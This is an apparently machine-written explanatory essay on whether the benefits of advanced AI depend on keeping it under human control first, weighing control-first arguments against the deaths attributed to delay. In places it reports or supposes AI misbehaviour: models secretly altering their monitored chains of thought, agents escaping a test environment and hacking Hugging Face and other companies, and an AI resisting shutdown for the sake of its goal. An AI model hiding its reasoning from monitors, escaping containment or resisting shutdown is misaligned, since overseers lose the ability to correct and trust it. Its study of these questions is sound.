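# Does ending disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity require keeping control of advanced AI first?

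## The three goals, human control, and what "first" means

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to help end disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity. Many of them also think people could lose control of the systems that would do this. These hopes and fears are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which companies are still trying to build. AGI would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would be far more capable than the best humans at nearly all of them.

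The disagreement is about two claims. The dependence claim is that the large benefits of advanced AI will arrive only if humans keep control of it. The trade-off claim is that more control means slower or smaller benefits. People who make the trade-off claim point to the deaths, illness and poverty that occur while the world waits for a benefit. Weighing the two claims requires tests for whether each goal has been met, and fixed meanings for "control" and "first".

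### The three goals

"Ending disease" can mean curing diseases, eradicating them or halting ageing. A cure removes a disease only from the people who receive it, so many people could still be sick even if every disease had a cure.

Eradication has a technical meaning. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Walter Dowdle reported a scale from a 1997 workshop on infectious disease. The lowest step is control, which in public health means holding a disease down to a locally acceptable level through continued effort, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means no new cases in a defined area, and it also takes continued effort, as with neonatal tetanus. Eradication means no new cases anywhere, permanently, so the effort can stop, as it did with smallpox. Extinction means the infectious agent no longer exists in nature or in the laboratory, and it had no example.

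Dowdle notes that control and elimination also make sense for non-infectious diseases. Cancer and heart disease have no infectious agent to wipe out worldwide, so the strictest test that fits all disease is elimination in every country, sustained by continuing care. Eradication is hard even for infections. A task force that reviewed more than 80 candidate diseases in 1993 judged six eradicable, although Dowdle adds that new tools can change such a verdict quickly. Halting ageing is a different and more ambitious goal. One could tell that medicine had reached it if a person's risk of dying in the coming year stopped rising with age.

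The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the official line for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day, in international dollars at 2021 prices, a unit that adjusts for what money buys in each country. The Bank took the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, found the median ($3.04, the line of Burkina Faso) and rounded it. The previous line was $2.15 at 2017 prices. Together, the new line, price data and surveys raised the count for 2022 by about 125 million people, to 838 million, though people's living conditions had not changed. The meaning of "ending" extreme poverty also varies. The United Nations aims to eradicate it, while the World Bank aims for less than 3% of the world's population, which would leave up to roughly 240 million people below the line. Under either target, someone living on $3.10 a day no longer counts as extremely poor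 but is still very poor.

Energy scarcity has no such line, and people use the term for three different shortages. It can mean a lack of access, where some households don't have enough electricity and clean fuel for their basic needs. It can mean high prices, which limit what families and industries can do. Or it can mean that the world's total supply is too small for uses that are out of reach today. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, writing as the head of Microsoft AI, wants energy that is more plentiful, cheaper and cleaner, and predicts cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, expects energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Both are writing about price and supply. Access could lag well behind, since output could double while data centres absorb the increase and remote villages stay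 unconnected. Only access has a natural end point, because demand tends to grow as energy gets cheaper.

All three goals are outcomes, which makes them more demanding than a standard common in AI safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the benefits of superintelligence as secured once some humans are in a position to realise them. His condition would be met even if those humans could use it to cure cancer and chose not to, though the goal of ending disease would not be. Whatever control of AI contributes, somebody must still build and pay for the clinics and power lines.

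### Three things called control

In the narrowest sense, control is the power to stop or correct a system. People have this control if they can successfully switch the system off or retrain it, even if it is more capable than they are.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four ways an AI system might follow instructions, which are summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). Under explicit control, the system obeys orders to the letter, which is unsafe because literal readings go wrong, and sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey me". Under implicit control, it interprets the order with common sense. Under intention-based control, it works out what the person probably wants and does that. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, doing what it believes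 people would approve of. Each step makes badly worded orders less dangerous but relies more on the system's own judgement, so its behaviour becomes harder to predict and steer.

People may be able to stop an AI system without being able to direct it, or the reverse. For example, a chatbot that doesn't follow a request to be brief is still easy to switch off. A system that runs a power grid may carry out every instruction for years, yet be impossible to switch off without causing a blackout.

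The broadest sense of control concerns the direction humanity as a whole takes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In its example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a great harvest. The paper distinguishes control of AI systems from control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. It argues that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose the second kind just by causing disruption, without any AI taking charge. One group can also have control in this sense while others lack it. A company, for example, could command its system perfectly while everyone else has no say in what the system does to them.

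"Human control" on its own combines the two narrower senses and means people's continuing ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, including when it is more capable than they are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

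Definitions of losing control differ more widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of them and found no consensus, even on whether the loss must be irreversible. They propose three degrees: deviation, which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and takes great effort to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Definitions also differ on consent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people cede control passively, while Carlsmith excludes voluntary transfers of power and reserves the term for AI systems that take power in ways nobody intended. For the question of benefits, loss of control can be defined as a state in which people can no longer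 correct or stop AI systems that shape important outcomes. Under that definition, whether a handover counts as a loss of control depends on whether people can reverse it, not on whether they made it willingly.

### Control and alignment

An AI system is aligned if its own aims match what people want. Control depends on what people can do to the system. Suleyman makes much the same distinction between containing a system and making it care enough about humans not to harm them.

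A system can be under control without being aligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong aim, but the researchers could still switch it off. Developers can try to keep a more capable misaligned system under control by restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

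Whether a system can be aligned without being controllable is more contentious. Suppose a system whose goal is to end disease resists a shutdown order because it calculates that a million people would die if it stopped. Its goal matches what people want from it, but they cannot stop it. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system remains controllable, but they mean one aligned with its developers' objectives, and developers ordinarily intend to keep the power to intervene. A system aligned with human welfare in general would not necessarily remain controllable. Whether an aligned system is controllable therefore depends on whose wishes it serves and whether those wishes include being able to stop it.

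Perfect aims would not make an AI system completely safe. Stix and colleagues point out that an aligned system can still malfunction, which is a reason to want an off switch even for a system we trust.

### Three readings of "requires first"

The strongest reading is strict necessity, meaning that the world will not reach the three goals without human control. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this view. Amodei says he focuses on the risks of AI because they are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, though he means all the risks, of which losing control is one. Strict necessity is also the easiest reading to refute, because a single other route to a goal would disprove it. Ordinary medicine and economic growth might achieve a goal without advanced AI, or an aligned system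 that nobody could stop might achieve it.

A second reading concerns order in time, and its supporters disagree about what control should come before. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) puts control before deployment, saying that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. Altman wants to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so its designers must give it human-friendly motivations from the start. Bostrom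 and Altman ask for alignment first, which may or may not bring control with it, as the shutdown example shows.

Putting control first in time does not imply that the three goals strictly require it. The Future of Life Institute, for example, would prohibit only superintelligence and expects that innovative AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity." Even if control is necessary, it might not come first, because people might learn how to achieve it only by building and studying the systems in question.

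The weakest reading is that control raises the chance of reaching the goals. Almost everyone in the debate could accept this, so the remaining disagreement is over how large the increase is and what would have to be given up for it.

### How both claims can be true

The dependence claim describes what happens if control fails, and the trade-off claim describes what has to be given up to prevent that failure. Both can be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this dilemma for policymakers: keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while broad deployment may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

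A simple model makes the point exact. Let p be the chance that people keep control, V the value AI delivers if they do, and s the effort that goes into safety. Then

expected benefit = p(s) × V(s).

Multiplying p by V expresses the dependence claim, because if p is zero, the product is zero however large V is. The trade-off claim is that V falls as s rises, through delay or the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system safer. If safety work made systems more useful, V would rise with s and there would be no trade-off. More safety effort increases the product as long as it raises p by a larger factor than it shrinks V.

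Suppose people have an 80% chance of keeping control and the value at stake is 1, so the expected benefit is 0.80. If extra safety effort raises the chance to 90% but the delay reduces the value by 5%, the expected benefit rises to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the effort is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the delay reduces the value by one ninth, or about 11%, because 0.90 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.80. Someone who expects a 15% loss should reject the same effort, even if they fully agree that the benefits depend on control.

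How much value is worth giving up depends heavily on the starting chance of keeping control. Moving from 10% to 20% is also a gain of ten points, but it doubles the chance, so it would justify giving up as much as half the value. Moving from 98% to 99% justifies giving up only about 1%. People who think control is likely anyway therefore have a reason to object to delay, even if they care just as much about safety.

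The model also assumes that losing control has exactly zero value, which both sides can dispute. If uncontrolled AI would still deliver half the value, the break-even loss in the example drops from 11% to about 5.6%. If losing control would be as bad as the benefits are good, the break-even loss rises to about 22%. Formal risk models use death rates and dates instead of a single percentage for lost value.

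There are four positions on whether control of advanced AI must come first. Some think people should secure control before anyone builds the most capable systems. Others think control slows progress and that lives are lost because of the delay. A third group would seek most of the benefits from limited AI systems, which handle a restricted range of tasks or have little freedom to act alone. A fourth group thinks human control is not enough for a good outcome, or not needed for one.

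## The case for securing control first

People who want to secure control before anyone builds the most capable systems share an argument, though few of them set it out step by step. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Gains as large as ending disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity need AI systems more capable than people.
2. Such systems pursue the aims they in fact have, which may not be the aims their developers intended.
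3. If those aims differ from ours and we cannot correct the systems, resources and decisions will go to something other than what people want.
4. That loss may be permanent.
5. So the gains depend on human control.

An "aim" here is whatever outcome a system's behaviour reliably steers towards. It does not require feelings or consciousness.

### Do the gains need superhuman systems?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) contains an early version of the argument. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total has since passed 11,000. The signatories reasoned that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, and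 added that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable".

That is a claim about what AI could make possible, while the premise is about what the goals require. Suleyman comes closer to the premise when he writes that without AI, the gains of the next few decades "look much harder to come by", though harder does not mean impossible. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, says he moved into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments, which is a claim about how fast they can be found, not about whether finding them requires AI.

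Some people who want control first argue that superintelligence isn't needed at all. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, collects reasons signatories gave for supporting the Statement on Superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and expects controllable tools to deliver AI's benefits more reliably. The actor Stephen Fry and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore say much the same.

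If Harari is right, controllable tools are the other way to reach these goals without first securing control of superintelligence. Keeping the gains would still depend on either controlling superintelligence or not building it. If ordinary medicine ended malaria and somebody then built a superintelligence that nobody could correct, people could lose the clinics and supply chains that keep malaria away.

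### Aims and resources

A system pursues the aims it has, almost by definition, but it is harder to know whether developers can give it the aims they intend and check that they succeeded. An AI trained to collect a coin kept running to the coin's old location after the coin was moved, which shows that training can produce an aim other than the intended one. In October 2026 Sam Altman said that no lab had solved alignment. He told Fortune, in an interview relayed in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, that he gets nervous when he hears rumours of people who carry on training because they think their model is "a nice guy".

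Checking a system's aims is also hard. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed evidence that models had altered their own chains of thought, the written reasoning that developers read to monitor them. Suleyman called the changes messages to a future version of the same AI and said nobody knew why the AI had left them, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*.

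Training can give an AI system the wrong aims, so the case for securing control first doesn't depend on a system changing its aims later. This answers an objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which argues that fears of superintelligence rest on a science-fiction plot in which a system escapes, reprograms itself and adopts new goals.

An AI system with the wrong aims could harm people without being hostile to them. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces an explanation by the researcher Daniel Dewey. Many tasks go better with more physical resources, so a very capable system could take control of resources that people would rather use in other ways. For example, a drug-discovery system might learn to maximise the number of compounds that pass a laboratory test. It could get more passes with more computers and electricity, and nothing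 in that aim would lead it to reserve power for hospitals or get the drugs manufactured.

The size of the loss depends on how much power the system has and how far its aims are from ours. Altman counts social media feeds as misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Yet people still get plenty of use from these feeds, and governments can regulate them. Dewey's warning that we "could be left with almost no resources" is about systems much more powerful than people. This part of the argument therefore supports the dependence claim much more strongly for superintelligence than for the AI most people use today.

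### Why the loss might be permanent

Whether a loss of control is permanent matters because people could repair a temporary one. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, made this point in a commentary carried by the radio station WFDD. He said people invented the fire extinguisher after making mistakes with fire, and seat belts after making mistakes with cars. But he calls learning from mistakes "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where even one mistake is unacceptable. He prefers the approach of the leaders of the Apollo programme, who thought through everything that could go wrong before they sent astronauts to the moon.

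Tegmark doesn't explain why a mistake with superintelligence would be final. The most likely reason is that if people lost the ability to correct a system more capable than they are, the system could prevent them from regaining that ability.

OpenAI partly answered Tegmark's worry in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which proposed releasing less powerful systems first and learning from them while the stakes are low, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. But OpenAI also accepted part of the worry in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that with a possible existential risk "we can't just be reactive".

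Starting with weak systems works to the extent that the lessons carry over to strong ones. Lessons about shutdown might not, because developers can switch off a weak system even if it resists but may be unable to switch off a strong one. An incident in 2026 gave some support both to starting with weak systems and to the worry that the lessons won't carry over. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the incident surprised him and led to OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. OpenAI survived the mistake and learned from it, but years of releasing weaker models had not prepared the company for the incident.

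If a single failure could be irreversible, control has to be in place before the first system that could cause one. This premise supports reading "first" as earlier in time, but it gives no reason to hold back weaker systems until the problem of controlling superintelligence is solved.

### What follows from the premises

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The loss happens only if a system has the wrong aims *and* people cannot correct it. Right aims would prevent it, and so would the power to correct. Let a be the chance that a system's aims match ours, and c the chance that people could correct the system if they didn't. Then

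chance of avoiding the loss = a + (1 − a) × c.

If a, the chance that the system is aligned, is 70% and people have no way to correct it, the chance of achieving the gains is also 70%. If people would have an even chance of correcting a misaligned system, it rises to 85%. Control therefore makes the gains more likely whenever alignment is uncertain. This is the weakest of the three readings. Strict necessity follows only if a is close to zero, because the gains then depend almost entirely on correction.

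Capability also matters in this formula because a more capable system could be better at resisting correction, so c may fall as the possible gains grow. The formula leaves out reasons for wanting control over an aligned system, such as the possibility that it could malfunction.

### What should come before what

The 2015 letter called for research on the grounds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but it set no conditions on building them. Its signatories included Suleyman and the other two founders of the AI company DeepMind, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who now want nobody to build superintelligence. A related document from the same period, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, summed up the control problem as a question for someone who has already built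 the system, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" Over the next decade, several of the letter's signatories made control or alignment a condition for going ahead.

Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, defined containment as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for constraining technology. Without it, he wrote, any discussion of a technology's benefits is "inconsequential". In a November 2025 essay, he committed Microsoft AI to putting humans first and to faster innovation, "but in that order", which he explained as "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating".

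The same essay suggests that this order would be very hard to follow for a general superintelligence. Because such a system could keep improving itself, Suleyman says, people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer about how to guarantee this. If he is right, people would have to maintain control for as long as the system exists, so they could never finish securing it before turning to the benefits. He proposes building systems for specific domains instead, with real restrictions on their autonomy.

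Suleyman also puts control before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote in January 2026, comparing alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely", as NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports. In the formula's terms, he wants to raise c before anyone relies on a. He has since made alignment a condition as well, telling Axios at the end of November 2026 that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

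Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* puts alignment first and wide access second. He describes solving alignment as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Wide access includes keeping superintelligence from being too concentrated in any person, company or country. The prospect of wide access is a reason to solve alignment first because, as Altman notes, even a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the system.

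In a November 2025 statement, OpenAI asked for both safeguards only before deployment, so a company could comply and still train a system it cannot control. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not even train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports.

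On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They want the industry to limit how far AI can surpass people, and to raise the limit as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. They no longer think alignment is enough. Even with perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Mint, *'People must remain in control of future'*).

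The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

Under OpenAI's position, a developer could decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough, whereas the Statement requires a broad consensus, which has to include scientists who don't work for the developer. The Statement's condition about public support is separate from the dependence argument, since the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought controllable. In a US poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable,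 and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

Signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause the institute sought in 2023. The wording allows both descriptions because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date. The prohibition would last until those conditions were met, if they can be.

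### The strictest form

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that control must come first, add that nobody currently knows how to achieve it, and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, which they wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others, argues that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert the catastrophe.

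These writers put both a and c in the formula above near zero for any superintelligence built with current methods, and they expect it to cause human extinction. They therefore think waiting gives up very little, because if building superintelligence now would kill everyone, people would benefit from any cures only briefly.

Their claim that progress will not stop at the human level is also an objection to OpenAI's plan to learn from weaker systems. They point out that within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals at Go to never losing to the best. If general AI moved through the human range that fast, developers would have little time to practise on systems that are nearly as capable as people but still correctable. Go is a narrow case, though, with fixed rules and a clear winner, so mastering it requires less learning than running a laboratory or an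 economy.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (September 2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe OpenAI agents that got onto the internet, coordinated to acquire resources and hacked other companies. This is good evidence that capable systems can pursue aims their developers did not intend, but weaker evidence that people could not recover, because by the same account these groups of agents were wiped out several times over the summer.

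Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, reaches the same practical conclusion in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He sees "no technical solution in sight" for keeping people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are, and argues that capabilities are growing much faster than research into controlling them. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he adds that slowing down would not address the threat. He reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. In the US Congress, ControlAI has circulated its own draft bill, which would let other AI development continue.

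Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable.

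The two sides are closer in logic than their proposals suggest. MIRI's forecast explicitly assumes something like current understanding and methods, so better methods could change it. Amodei's confidence depends on developers making the right choices. They disagree about whether careful work on the systems companies can build now will yield methods that still work for superintelligence, and the dependence argument can't settle that question.

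### Benefits that arrive before any loss of control

One objection is that AI could bring large benefits before anyone loses control of it. Many supporters of control first expect this too. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI about as capable as that year's systems "should diffuse everywhere", with little new regulation. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for slower progress, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Some early benefits might also protect people from other disasters. The critic in Persuasion suggests that AI could help design a universal vaccine against dangerous viruses, including natural ones.

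This objection refutes the claim that people get nothing unless they first learn to control superintelligence. It is weaker against the claim that *ending* disease, poverty and energy scarcity depends on control, because most of those achievements need upkeep. An eradicated virus would stay gone, but keeping cancer deaths near zero would require working hospitals every year. Keeping people out of extreme poverty requires continuing income, and supplying energy requires fuel, equipment and repairs. An AI system that took those resources would undo the gains that depend on them, and human extinction would end all the benefits.

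The value of the early benefits depends on how long they last. Suppose AI starts to deliver them in five years, and people lose control of it ten years later, which ends the benefits. People would get ten years of benefits, compared with 95 over the next century if they had kept control. Someone who cares mostly about patients alive today might still value those ten years very highly, since many patients could not wait, while someone who gives equal weight to later generations would see them as a small part of what was at stake.

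The early benefits of AI also come from systems that people can still correct, so they are good evidence that controllable AI is valuable but little evidence of what an uncontrolled superintelligence would deliver.

### Saying "control first" while racing

The companies that say control must come first are also competing to build the most capable systems. In his essay, Altman describes OpenAI as "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

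Amodei defends building AI by arguing that if careful companies did not, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would build it instead. So Anthropic tries to succeed commercially while making safety something AI companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run this race on safety, which pushes its rivals to run both races.

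Whether an uncorrectable system would take resources from people doesn't depend on whether Altman or Amodei is sincere, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't refute the argument. The charge matters more as evidence about what companies will do. Suleyman concedes a "collective action problem", because less safe versions of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. A company that waits until it has control could fall behind one that doesn't.

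There is some evidence that companies will delay their own work for the sake of safety. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. These delays are strong evidence that the companies take control seriously, but they are short, and each company chose its own. Neither shows that a company would hold back for years if control proved that difficult, especially with a rival close behind.

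OpenAI points to the drawbacks of its pause in arguing for common standards, so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Rules that suit the leading companies could also protect their lead. Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, starting with agreements between pairs of countries, because a single uncontrolled system would threaten every country, including those that had refrained from building one.

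## The case that control slows progress

Some people want control first because of what everyone would lose if AI escaped correction, but their critics worry about the people who die during the wait. In the strongest form of their argument, the critics accept that people might lose control of AI. They argue that a world without advanced AI is dangerous too, so any measure that postpones AI should save more lives than are lost because of the delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

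Better medicine, cheaper energy and faster growth could prevent many of the deaths that happen today, the critics argue, and advanced AI would bring all of them sooner. Testing, licensing, pausing and prohibiting take time, and some of that time adds to the wait. Nobody can bring back the people who die during it. Their deaths are certain, while a loss of control is only possible. (It is not certain that AI would have saved them, though, so both sides of the comparison rest on a forecast.)

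Another argument is that regulators have a reason to be more cautious than the public interest requires, even when they are honest and competent. They are blamed if a product they approve kills people, because the victims can be identified, but the families of people who die waiting for a delayed product never find out that it would have saved them. This argument doesn't depend on any particular forecast about AI.

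### What a year of delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, the figure Bostrom uses. Multiplied by 365, that is about 62 million a year. Some people conclude that each day of delay costs 170,000 lives, but this would be true only if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived. A better estimate is

extra deaths = D × 62 million × f × k,

where D is the length of the delay in years, f is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent, and k is the share of the delay that actually reaches patients. Nobody knows f or k. Some illustrative values show how much depends on them:

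| Share of deaths AI would prevent (f) | Share of the delay that reaches patients (k) | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 62 million |
| 50% | 100% | 31 million |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5 million |
| 10% | 25% | 1.55 million |

The correction makes the estimated harm from delay much smaller, though not negligible. The lowest figure is a fortieth of the highest, but it is still more than the number of people who die on the world's roads each year.

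The forum post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* notes that illness causes the overwhelming majority of deaths, so f could plausibly be high if AI does what its developers hope. But a cure also has to reach patients. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an essay about the lives that slowing AI might cost, points out that cures already exist for many diseases, and asks why the companies that own AI would look after people who are poor and sick. The share f should also exclude deaths that ordinary medicine would have prevented anyway. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper complain that it gives this possibility too little attention, and Bostrom agrees that a large fall in mortality without AGI would make waiting less harmful.

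The value of k depends on what is holding medicine back. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a year without better AI models delays treatment by much less than a year. The value also depends on which AI developers pause. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by six weeks, a period in which about 7 million people die worldwide. Very few of those deaths could be due to Anthropic's decision, since rival companies were still working and its existing models were still available.

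Delaying a medical discovery by a year delays its benefits by a year, however long the treatment takes to reach patients. Suppose a treatment takes 12 years to pass through trials and reach most patients, and then prevents 10 million deaths a year. If scientists discover it in 2030, it starts preventing deaths on that scale in 2042. If they discover it in 2031, it starts in 2043, and 10 million people die in 2042 who would otherwise have lived. If the treatment took only two years to reach patients, the same delay would lead to just as many deaths, but they would be different people, dying in 2032. In either case the delay causes no deaths in 2030, and anything AI might discover this year would come too late for most of the people dying today.

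A long gap also leaves time to make up for a late discovery, because shortening trials or rollout by a year saves as many people as making the discovery a year earlier. Doing so doesn't require accepting less control over AI. The discussion under the forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* separates two questions that people often confuse: whether superintelligence could stop ageing within a few years, and whether hardly anyone would then be dying of age-related disease. The post itself argues that the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into superintelligence would defeat ageing sooner if spent directly on longevity research.

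Even a very good drug can take a long time to get from discovery to widespread use. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, point out that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but that it stayed a laboratory curiosity until the 1940s, when wartime investment made large-scale fermentation possible. Engineers borrowed methods from the manufacture of explosives, aviation fuel and rubber. MRI scanners depended even more on advances outside medicine. No amount of medical research could have produced one in 1925, because a scanner needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and affordable computers, which arrived only in the 1970s.

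From these cases Barnett and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to new medicine is that the world economy is too small. They want AI systems that can do most kinds of work, so that new industries can develop and supply future medicine. If they are right, rules that slow AI across the economy would lead to many deaths, and rules that slow only medical AI to few. But their argument also implies that the benefits would take longer to arrive, because people would have to build the industries before anyone could receive the cures.

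### Andreessen: slowing AI as a form of murder

The best-known statement of the trade-off claim is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He thinks lasting growth has to come from technology because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he adds that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create. If that holds for AI, the public loses far more from a delay than the AI companies do.

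Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they happen because someone blocked the AI that would have prevented them.

The first claim is too broad, since slowing down an AI system that makes advertisements probably causes no deaths. The second ignores intent, because someone who delays a system to test it is trying to prevent deaths, and may be right. The same standard would apply to people who release AI too early. Fortune (2023) made this point in a reply to the manifesto, asking about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. It also asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The later Statement on Superintelligence would delay cures only if they need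 superintelligence or would come sooner with it.

Andreessen takes control for granted, writing that we "will always be the masters of technology", and doesn't argue that the benefits would survive losing it. He lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, but doesn't estimate how large the risk is. Readers who share his confidence can ignore the dependence claim, but the manifesto is unlikely to persuade anyone else, because he doesn't explain why people's mastery of earlier machines would extend to systems more capable than people.

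### Barnett: is blocking a cure a harm?

Matthew Barnett makes a more careful case. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI that automates software engineering, so he too has a commercial interest in faster progress. He thinks we should usually favour actions that help the billions of people alive now, or soon to be born, over speculative effects millions of years away. He argues that pausing AI would probably do grave harm to those billions by delaying medical advances. He has estimated that a ten-year delay to major medical discoveries could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

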